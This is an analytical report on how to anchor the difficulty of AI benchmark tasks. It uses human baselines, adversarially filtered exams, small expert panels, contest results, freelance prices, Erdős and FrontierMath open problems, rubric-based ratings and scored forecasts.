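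AI systems earn points on ARC-AGI-3 for using few actions. A system that finishes a level scores (h/a)² for it, where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the system took, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. The baseline comes from a person in the middle of those who finished the level, such as the third best of five. People who failed the level don't affect it. A system that completes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%.

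In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. When the software also preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100% with its reasoning preserved.

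Researchers therefore need to report the AI system's test conditions as carefully as those for people. OpenAI had already made this complaint in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings let its GPT-5.6 model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so testing the model with both settings enabled seems closer to the human test.

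### Questions kept because AI systems failed them

GPQA Diamond and the ARC-AGI benchmarks select questions by how people did on them, while Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) selects them by how AI systems did, a method called adversarial filtering. The researchers invited specialists to submit difficult academic questions and tested each one on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers. The public test has 2,500 questions.

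This kind of filter makes the starting score too low. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any attempt. It answers them once, and the test's builders keep only the 500 or so it got wrong, so its recorded score on those questions is 0%. If it takes them again, it will score about 50%. This would look like a large improvement, even though the model hasn't changed.

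The bias is smaller when the model can never answer many of the questions. Suppose it can never answer 500 of the 1,000 and has a 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly. The filter keeps about 750 questions, and on a second run the model gets about 125 of them right, or 17%.

The rebound was even smaller on Humanity's Last Exam. When Phan and colleagues ran four of the filtering models on the finished test, the models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, so most of the questions were too hard for them. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero, but the 30-point rise that Stanford HAI reported is too large to be the result of luck in the filtering.

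Adversarial filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models can answer 80% of the other 970. The filter keeps 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%.

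Human review should catch some of these, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the official answers in the public set. For biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one expert's dissent counted as disagreement. Not every disagreement is an error. In several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that settled the question. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original test in its index of AI ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version.

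Even without mistakes, the filter is a poor measure of how hard the questions are for people. A question got into the exam because a handful of models from 2024 got it wrong, which doesn't show how many specialists would. Some questions test knowledge of local customs, which could be easy for anyone who lives in the right place.

### What a small panel can establish

Most expert baselines involve only a few people per question. Suppose three experts try a task and all of them fail. If each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all three fail is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. Three failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a task that most experts could solve. If n people all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the solve rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

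| People who tried, none successfully | Highest solve rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The same reasoning applies to successes. Both experts answered each GPQA Diamond question correctly, but two correct answers are compatible with a solve rate as low as 22% on any single question.

Choosing the tasks that everyone failed makes this worse. If half of all experts could solve each of 1,000 tasks, and three experts tried each one, all three would fail about 125 of the tasks by chance. A benchmark of "tasks that experts cannot do" made from those 125 would have the same flaw as the 500 questions that the model failed, because new experts would solve half of the 125 tasks.

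The size of the panel also affects which puzzles pass a rule like ARC-AGI's. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. A puzzle that 62% of people can solve has a 38% chance of passing with a panel of two, because both must solve it, and a 99.9% chance with a panel of ten, where any two solvers are enough. Even a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of passing with a panel of ten. The label "solvable by ordinary people" can therefore cover a wide range of difficulty, including puzzles that nearly everyone fails.

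Differences in what people know add to the problem. One ARCANA puzzle depended on Kepler's second law, which describes how a planet's speed changes along its orbit. Only one of the six participants knew the law, and that person alone solved the puzzle. ARCANA kept the puzzle even though it failed the two-solver rule. A different group of six might have included two people who knew the law.

An average over a whole test is much more reliable than the rate for one question. With two experts answering each of GPQA's 448 questions, there are 896 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on a score of 65% would be about three percentage points. But each expert answered many questions, so the answers are not fully independent, and a few unusually strong or weak experts can shift the average. Adding experts therefore improves reliability more than asking the same experts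 more questions.

A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, however large the panel. If every expert fails to solve either of two problems in half an hour, both problems get the same rate, even if one would take an afternoon and mathematicians have failed to solve the other for a century.

### Weak baselines and the cost of better ones

Many published human baselines are too incomplete to support the claim that an AI system has matched or beaten people. *HumanVQA* found other gaps in its audit besides missing time limits. Two of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline reported no numerical human score. All 49 tested image understanding, but only one gave the screen resolution people used.

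Even well-documented baselines leave some uncertainty. Chollet and colleagues give the average time for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as 2.7 minutes, while the ARC-AGI-3 paper, from the same organisation, puts it at about five. Chollet and colleagues also point out that independent studies of the first ARC-AGI used different participants, incentives, time limits and interfaces, so their results are hard to compare.

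The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers most of these gaps. Under this standard, developers should report details of the participants, their scores, their working conditions, and any important difference between the human and AI tests. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and say where their alternative reference point comes from.

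Reporting these details takes little effort, because whoever ran the test already knows the time limit and the pay. Recruiting more people costs money, but the amount is modest for tests of ordinary reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation paid its 486 participants $115–140 per session and $5 per solved game. If each participant came once, their pay totaled between $56,000 and $83,000, excluding staff and premises. Running GPT-6 Astra once on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions cost $26,000. Paying the human panel therefore cost about as much as two or three such runs, and its results serve as the baseline for every later model.

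Experts are more expensive. Having ten specialists spend half an hour on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions would take 990 hours and cost about $99,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Doing the same for all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam would take 12,500 hours and cost $1.25 million, two and a half times the exam's $500,000 prize fund for question writers. Even that much money might not be enough, because the exam covers more than a hundred subjects and some may not have ten available specialists.

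A cheaper option is to test people on a random sample of the exam's questions. Having ten specialists answer each of 200 questions would cost about $100,000 and give a good estimate of how often experts fail the exam's questions overall. The other 2,300 questions would have no individual ratings, which matters if the aim is to predict which questions AI systems will answer next.

A human baseline needs to be more precise when the model's score is close to the experts' average. Suppose 19 experts average 42%, and their individual scores typically differ from that average by 15 points. The 95% margin of error on the average is then about seven points. That is precise enough to show that a model scoring 80% does better than the typical expert, but not to show that a model scoring 45% does. Developers could start with a small panel and pay for more experts only when a model's score comes close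 to the human one.

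## Reading difficulty from contests, prices and unsolved problems

Expert panels are expensive, but people have already spent far more effort on some tasks than a researcher could pay for, and they recorded it for their own reasons. Contest organisers publish times and scores, clients pay for freelance jobs, and mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. If a record is older than the AI systems, their results cannot have influenced it.

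### Contest times and scores

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams attack deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text, and the organisers log when each team submits it. Cybench, a benchmark from 2024, takes its tasks from such competitions and measures each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is the time that passed before any human team solved it.

The first solve time is in minutes, like METR's task lengths, but it measures the fastest team instead of a typical successful person, so it depends on how many teams entered. If one team in ten can solve a task within an hour, the chance that at least one team does so is 41% with five teams and over 99.9% with 100. The same task would therefore look easier in a larger competition.

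Teams also choose which tasks to try first. If every team ignores a two-hour task for the first ten hours, its first solve time is twelve hours. Several teammates may share the work, so one hour of contest time can include several hours of labour. The first team to solve a task may also have seen the trick it relies on before. A system that handles tasks with a one-hour first solve time is therefore not equivalent to one with a one-hour time horizon on METR's tasks.

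Mathematics olympiads record failures as well as successes. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives some 600 contestants the same six problems and marks each answer out of seven. A problem's difficulty can then be measured by its average mark, or by the share of contestants who fall short of full marks. With that many contestants, a full-marks rate of 3% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is more precise than a panel of three or ten experts can be. The whole distribution of marks is more informative than the average, because an average of 3.5 could mean that half the contestants solved the problem and half scored zero, or that everyone earned about half the marks.

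The marks come from teenagers who have trained for years on this kind of problem, so a topic that training camps neglect will look harder than it is. Contestants also get three problems a day and may run out of time before the last, which lowers its marks. Even so, the marks agreed with an AI result in 2025. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six IMO problems under contest time limits, scoring 35 out of 42. It missed the problem on which the human contestants did worst. One contest is thin evidence, but we would expect this result if human marks are a relevant anchor for how hard a problem is for AI.

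### Prices for freelance work

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in 2025, consists of software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each with the amount the client paid. A model that completes a job is credited with that amount. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a wider range of freelance work, including design, video and architecture. It records what each project cost and how long the freelancer took. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version.

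A price is roughly the hours a job takes multiplied by an hourly rate. A $600 job might be 20 hours of routine work at $30 an hour or four hours of specialist work at $150. The routine job is five times as hard measured in hours, but the two are equally hard measured by price. Price can be a better measure than the time people take because it also reflects how scarce the required skills are.

Besides difficulty, the price of a freelance job depends on where the freelancer lives, how urgent the job is, how many people bid and how much the client can afford. In SWE-Lancer, the client sometimes raised its offer because nobody had delivered an acceptable fix. A high price can therefore mean that earlier attempts failed, or that the first offer was too low for anyone to try.

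Scoring a model by its total earnings makes the result depend heavily on a few expensive jobs. Suppose 99 jobs pay $100 each and one pays $10,000. A model that completes every job except the $10,000 one has finished 99% of the jobs but earned just under half the money.

Prices are also independent of AI only if they are old enough. Freelancers who use AI can work faster and charge less, so a price agreed in 2026 partly reflects what AI systems can do. To keep the measure of difficulty fixed, researchers have to keep using the original price, adjusted at most for inflation.

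### Why age cannot rank open problems

An unsolved problem has no solving time, and usually no market price, so people often describe its difficulty by its age. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used the time mathematicians took to settle conjectures as a possible guide to theoretical problems in AI. It relied on conjectures that people remembered, which it warns may be unrepresentative, partly because especially hard conjectures are more notable.

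The age of a problem doesn't show how much work people have done on it. Two problems may each have been open for 50 years, even though two people have seriously tried to solve the first and 200 have tried the second. If every attempt has the same independent 10% chance of succeeding, the first problem has an 81% chance of remaining unsolved, and the second has a chance of less than one in a billion.

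The 95% confidence bound used for expert panels also applies here. The upper bound on the success rate is 78% for the first problem and 1.5% for the second. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2). That is 25% for the first problem and about 0.5% for the second, a 50-fold difference even though both problems are 50 years old.

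The count of attempts doesn't prove that the second problem is harder, because the first may be impossible and two failures are too few to tell. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but mathematicians share methods and beliefs, and 200 people who try the same approach provide much less evidence than 200 who try different ones. Few people publish their failures, so the number of attempts is usually unknown, though it can be estimated by asking mathematicians. According to 3Blue1Brown, the problems in Epoch AI's pilot set of open problems differ in how many mathematicians have tried them.

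Neglected problems also build up on any list of open problems. Say a list has 100 easy problems, and each attempt at one has a 50% chance of solving it. If 50 of them get five attempts each, only one or two of those will still be open. If nobody tries the other 50, all of them will be. Nearly every easy problem left on the list is then there because nobody tried it, and it has been open as long as the hard ones.

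### The list of Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He offered prizes for some answers, from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he considered important or difficult. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting the questions for personal use in early 2023. He put a couple of hundred on erdosproblems.com and had catalogued nearly 1,000 by August 2025. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

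On 31 October 2025, Bloom's site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. An open problem was not necessarily one that anyone had tried and failed to solve. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered across many sources, so it is hard to tell whether a problem is unsolved or whether someone solved it decades ago and most mathematicians forgot. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI systems had solved any, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, some because someone had rediscovered an old proof.

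Mathematicians had given these problems extremely uneven attention. Some were the subject of many papers, while others had appeared once in an Erdős paper and had no known follow-up. Bloom has criticised the use of the full list as a benchmark for this reason. He writes in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) that the problems "vary hugely in difficulty, importance, and the amount of effort previously invested".

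### What AI solved in 2025 and 2026

The first successes were often rediscoveries. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 on batches of the problems and announced a proof of #333. Within hours, another user of the site found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. AI systems also produced a proof of #397, which was listed as an open problem but had already appeared on the 2012 test that China used to select high-school students for its IMO team.

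On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős Problem #728, about when certain numbers divide others, and the AI system Aristotle checked the proof formally. Nobody could find an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls #728 the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously. But the statement on the website had been too vague to make clear what Erdős had meant to ask. The problem may therefore have stayed open because the ambiguity put people off rather than because the proof was difficult.

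A more important result followed in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, #90 on the list, which dates from 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had arranged points in a grid to get slightly more than n pairs and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning the maximum grows no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem, and Erdős had offered $500 for a solution.

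*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that by 30 June 2026, a wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems listed about 60 cases in which AI had worked without significant human help. The wiki had more entries for human–AI collaborations (over 100) and for literature searches than for AI working alone.

In August, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open and seemed the most difficult and interesting. Most had received much attention in recent decades. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more.

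One of those three was #1, posed by Erdős in 1931 and probably the oldest open problem on the list. It concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not be, succeeding in two of four attempts. Of the 63 conjectures it never solved, 56 received between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in all. Ranking difficulty by age would have put #1 first, ahead of all 63.

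Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### How mathematicians explain the pattern

Bloom attributes many of the AI solutions to neglect. The problems were obscure and forgotten until the website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for #90, #146 and #183, which were famous in their fields and already had many partial results. Daniel Litt, a mathematician interviewed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, put the early AI-solved open problems at about the level of a low-tier or mid-tier IMO problem, which a strong student might solve in a couple of hours.

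Quanta Magazine attributes the prominence of Erdős problems among AI's successes mainly to their subject matter. Most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. It adds that the problems vary widely in difficulty, which suits a technology whose abilities also vary widely. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told the magazine that AI companies saw the problems as a benchmark because they were all in one place. If he is right, the problems are prominent partly because so many people have tried AI systems on them.

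Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, worked on several of the problems and started the wiki that tracks AI contributions. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) is cautious about drawing conclusions from the public evidence, because "successes are announced and failures are not". People also often don't report how many attempts they made or what the attempts cost. If hobbyists tried obscure problems first, those problems would make up most of the early successes even if they were no easier than well-known ones.

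Two Google DeepMind projects reported how many problems they covered, but their totals need careful interpretation. One team screened 700 problems marked open, solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Those nine measure literature searching, so the combined thirteen are not a success rate. Another team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 formally stated problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, and they count only four of these as unambiguously resolved.

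A problem's reputation can also affect the AI system directly. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. A model that recognises a famous problem might stop early for the same reason, and its failure would then be weak evidence that the problem was too hard for it.

For the famous problems, it also seems to have mattered whether people were looking for a proof or a counterexample. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture was true. People who believe a conjecture tend to look for a proof, so decades of failed proofs are weak evidence of how hard it is to find a counterexample. GPT-6 Astra's solution to #1 was also a counterexample. The number of attempts overstates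 the difficulty of such problems, because many of those attempts were searches for a proof that did not exist.

### Whether earlier records would have predicted the solutions

Nobody appears to have tested whether attempts, prizes or citations recorded before 2025 would have predicted which Erdős problems AI solved. A proper test would record these figures for every problem on the list at the end of 2024, then give each one to the same AI system with the same budget. Existing projects used different systems, so comparing their success rates is misleading. DeepMind's agent resolved 2.5% of its 353 statements, and GPT-6 Astra solved 2.9% of Bloom's 68 prominent problems. GPT-6 Astra was newer and probably much stronger, so the similar rates don't show that the prominent problems are as easy as the rest.

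*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) comes closest to such a test, though it uses conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences instead of Erdős problems. Adamczewski ran language models on 492 open conjectures and broke down the models' success rates by the conjecture's year, its proposer and the number of works citing the underlying sequence. The citation counts are a rough proxy, because a paper can cite a sequence without mentioning the conjecture about it. The range is also narrow, because the researchers who assembled the set had asked an AI model to leave out famous problems, and for 47% of the conjectures the encyclopedia lists no outside references to the sequence. One person proposed 37% of the conjectures, so the effects of age and proposer are hard to separate.

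The same models' results on the two benchmarks are stronger evidence. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 43–44% of a random sample of 100 of these little-known conjectures, at up to $200 per attempt. Neither solved any of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 per attempt. The difference is large and in the direction we would expect if unsolved problems that have received more attention are harder. But Bloom chose the problems for their apparent difficulty as well as their interest, so the selection was itself an expert rating of difficulty made in advance. Both benchmarks also required the proof-checking language Lean, in which conjectures about integer sequences are relatively easy to state.

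*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap. It tested seven AI models on 40 recently solved problems, each scored for importance. In 28 rounds where the models could not look up the solutions, they had 53 successes. Three problems with a score of 3 produced 44 of these in 84 opportunities, while the 21 problems with the top score of 5 produced one in 588 opportunities. However, the benchmark admitted problems with a score of 3 only if people had solved them, and these three had short solutions. Yao and colleagues also assembled the set after the solutions had appeared, so the scores are not strictly a difficulty anchor.

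There is even less evidence that a problem's age predicts its difficulty. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) reports 717 records of named open problems from mathematics papers whose authors disclosed substantial use of AI. Of the 329 with a known year, 92 dated from before 2000 and 36 from 2026 itself. The success rate at each age is unknown without a count of the problems of that age that AI systems tried and failed to solve. Some of the records are also wrong. The oldest supposedly open problem listed as resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, from 1913, which Trygve Nagell had already proved in 1948.

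Erdős's prizes seem a better measure of difficulty in principle, because he set them decades before any AI system could attempt the problems. They reflected his own view of importance and difficulty rather than bids for the work, so they resemble expert ratings more than market prices. However, the amounts mix difficulty with interest, and many serious problems have no prize. Bloom's selection contains many problems with large prizes and many with none, and it omits some open problems with large prizes.

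The results suggest that a record of past attention to each problem would have helped predict which ones were solved early. But it would have been poor at predicting how long the famous problems would stay unsolved, since a quarter of Bloom's selection were solved within about three months.

Records of human effort will also become less useful for problems that stay open. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more. He told Quanta Magazine that "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore". If others do the same, a problem still open in 2036 will not have had ten more years of human work, even though it will be ten years older.

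## Recording ratings and predictions before the results

People produce contest results, prices and lists of unsolved problems for other purposes. A researcher can also ask people directly how hard a task is, or when an AI system will manage it, and record the answers with their dates. Recording a dated prediction or analysis plan before the results exist is called *pre-registration*. Asking people costs much less than timing a panel, and it works for tasks that nobody has finished, but their answers are opinions and may be wrong.

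### The tiers of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The tiers describe the training a person would need, so a Tier 4 problem stays in Tier 4 even after an AI system solves it.

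Fixed difficulty labels make progress easy to see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model scored 98% on a second version of the tier.

The change of version matters because Epoch AI reported in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. If a third of the official answers were wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 67%. But faulty answers can explain only a small part of the rise, because leaving out a faulty third would only raise GPT-5 Pro's score from 13% to about 19%.

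The tiers are a weaker guide to which problems a given model will solve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4, a modest gap between coursework and research. OpenAI funded the benchmark and holds the solutions to most of the problems. On the problems whose solutions it does not hold, the model scored higher on Tier 4 (55%) than on the lower tiers (42%). That group includes only 20 Tier 4 problems, so the margin of error is about 22 percentage points and the reversal may be due to chance. Still, these results are poor evidence that Tier 4 was harder for the model.

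### Ratings for problems that nobody has solved

In January 2026, Epoch AI released Open Problems, a collection of 14 further problems that had no known solution. The *FrontierMath* announcement describes it as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". The collection includes only problems whose solutions a computer program can check.

The mathematicians who contributed the problems rated in advance how significant a solution would be. They also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried to find one, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. Finally, they guessed how long the person best able to solve the problem would need to work on it full time to have an even chance of success. These guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the contributors stressed that they might be no better than noise. Even good guesses would not be comparable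 with METR's task times, which come from typical professionals.

Epoch AI groups the problems by significance, which is related to difficulty but not the same, since an important problem may have a short solution that everyone has missed. The table lists the four levels, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines them, and what happened to one problem at each level.

| Rating | Meaning | Example | Outcome in 2026 |
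|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two teams have worked on it | A Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | GPT-5.4 Pro solved it in the spring |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with it as typical output | The 2-adic absolute Galois group | GPT-5.6 Pro did most of the work on a proof in July |
| Major advance | People across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 | People working with AI found one by August |
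| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in mathematics | Deciding whether a knot has unknotting number one | Epoch AI withdrew it in July, because its program could not reliably recognise a correct solution |

These examples don't give a success rate for each level. The collection held 15 problems when AI had solved one. The blog post *Moderately Interesting* lists four of them as moderately interesting, five as solid results, three as major advances and three as breakthroughs. AI had solved none of the three breakthroughs, which is compatible with a solve rate as high as 63%, by the same calculation as for three experts who all fail. Some of the problems may also have no solution that a program could check. Epoch AI estimates that share at 10% to 40%, so a perfect solver might finish only 30 to 45 of the 50 problems that the collection held by July.

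To avoid revising its ratings later, Epoch AI chose the lower level when two seemed plausible, because "It would be disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved". According to the change log for its *FrontierMath* collection, Epoch AI nevertheless removed the hypergraph problem, the first that AI had solved, on 31 July after deciding "in hindsight" that it fell below the minimum for notability. The decision may be right. Thomas Bloom, who sits on the editorial board, writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that "mathematical tastes differ widely in the community (and the editorial board)". But the earlier rating is on record, so anyone can see that mathematicians considered the problem worth including before AI solved it.

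The January announcement also listed circumstances that would make an AI solution less impressive, so that nobody could invent them afterwards. For example, most of the solution might already be contained in an existing result, or a company might have spent a month of supercomputer time on a search. The announcement also mentioned possible collaborations between people and AI, but included only a promise to assess who had done what.

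A firmer rule would have helped with the M23 problem. One member of the team that solved it said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, and in August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. In September, after seeing several solutions that people would probably not have reached without AI, it introduced a third label, "human + AI", and suggested that anyone who needs only two categories count such cases as AI solutions. M23 seems to be one of these cases. If so, under two categories, the solution that counted as a human success in August became an AI success in September.

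A list fixed in advance also shows which problems AI failed to solve. By the end of July, AI had solved three of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The success rate is much harder to judge when a company chooses the problems and publishes the successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%, or 6% counting only the 63% of results that OpenAI described as full solutions. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. Advance ratings of all 4,000 problems would show whether the model had solved problems of all difficulties or mainly the easier ones.

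### Rating a question from its text

An expert who calls a problem a "solid result" gives one overall judgement. Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe method, published in *Nature* in 2026, breaks that judgement into parts using the 18 rubrics described earlier.

The method turns ratings into predictions in three steps. First, a language model rates each question with the rubrics. Second, the researchers plot one AI system's success rate against the level of each demand. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR's time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Third, they train a statistical model, which they call an assessor, to estimate the system's chance of success from a question's ratings. The assessor can then make predictions for questions the system has never seen.

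Microsoft Research, where some of the team worked, reported that the predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model. That number is hard to interpret alone, because if a system answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time. A comparison with other methods is more informative. Zhou and colleagues found that their assessor did better than predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, particularly on kinds of task and whole benchmarks missing from its training data. This suggests that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over to new material, which a label such as "level 4" on one benchmark does not.

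Using a language model as the rater brings back only part of the circularity that an anchor should avoid, because the rater's input never includes whether another system answered the question correctly. But the rater may miss the same things as the systems it helps to assess. If a puzzle contains a trap that most language models miss, the rater may miss it too and rate the puzzle as easy. Replacing the rater creates another problem. If researchers re-rated the questions every year with the latest model, and better models tended to find simpler routes to the answer, the ratings would fall as AI improved.

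Researchers can prevent the drift by keeping the ratings from one named version of one model, as they would keep an expert's original answers. To find shared blind spots, they need to compare those ratings with those of other raters. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's, and repeated the analysis with two other language models as raters. The human ratings are the more important check, because language models may all miss the same trap.

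One of the rubrics also concerns AI more than the task. It grades how unusual a question is, because a system may have seen a common question during training. This grade helps the assessor predict results, but a question could become more common on the internet without becoming easier for a person. Researchers who want a measure of difficulty independent of AI can leave this rubric out. Zhou and colleagues tested the assessor with and without it.

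### What makes a prediction usable

Ratings describe the task, while predictions are about how AI systems will perform on it. For a prediction to be useful later, somebody has to write down its exact wording, the date, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Without this record, people can reinterpret the prediction once they know the outcome, or misremember what they expected.

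Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. The 50% date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

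The survey also shows why readers need to know when a forecast was made. In 2023, its respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, a similar survey had put the 50% date for the same milestone at 2060, 13 years later. Readers also need to know the probability, since the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2027.

The rule for settling a prediction is the easiest part to get wrong. A prediction market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, at one point gave a 16% chance to 2025 and 41% to 2026. Its terms allowed any method except training on the test, and each question had to be answered at the first attempt. They did not cover what would happen if many of the official answers were wrong. If a third were, an honest system could not have scored 80% on the original set, though it might have scored over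 90% on a corrected one. A trader could therefore have judged AI progress perfectly and still lost money. A better rule would have specified the version of the test and how to settle the market if Epoch AI changed it.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier rule measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. The score is (p − o)², where p is the probability given to the event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A confident, correct forecast scores close to 0, a confident, wrong one close to 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

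For example, in *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, 118 people predicted how many solved problems Epoch AI's index would show on 1 May 2026. Together they gave a 29.3% chance to exactly two and 8.1% to more than two, leaving 62.6% for one or none. The result was one or none. If we treat this as a yes-or-no forecast of one or none, its score is (0.626 − 1)², or about 0.14. If the index had shown two or more, the score would have been 0.626², or about 0.39.

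The rule rewards people for stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100%, her expected score is 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. Any other answer also has a worse expected score than 70%.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. A better measure is the average score over many questions that do not all depend on the same thing. Someone who underestimates the overall pace of AI will probably be wrong about a mathematics test, a coding test and a reading test together, so those three errors should count as closer to one mistake than three.

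### How earlier forecasts turned out

The first large AI Impacts survey, from 2016, asked 352 researchers about specific tasks as well as about AI in general. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports some of their combined forecasts. The researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, and write a bestselling book by 2049. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, several years early. However, "passable" is a judgement made afterwards, and the survey had no panel of teachers to grade the essays, so the forecast is a good record of what researchers expected but can't be scored precisely.

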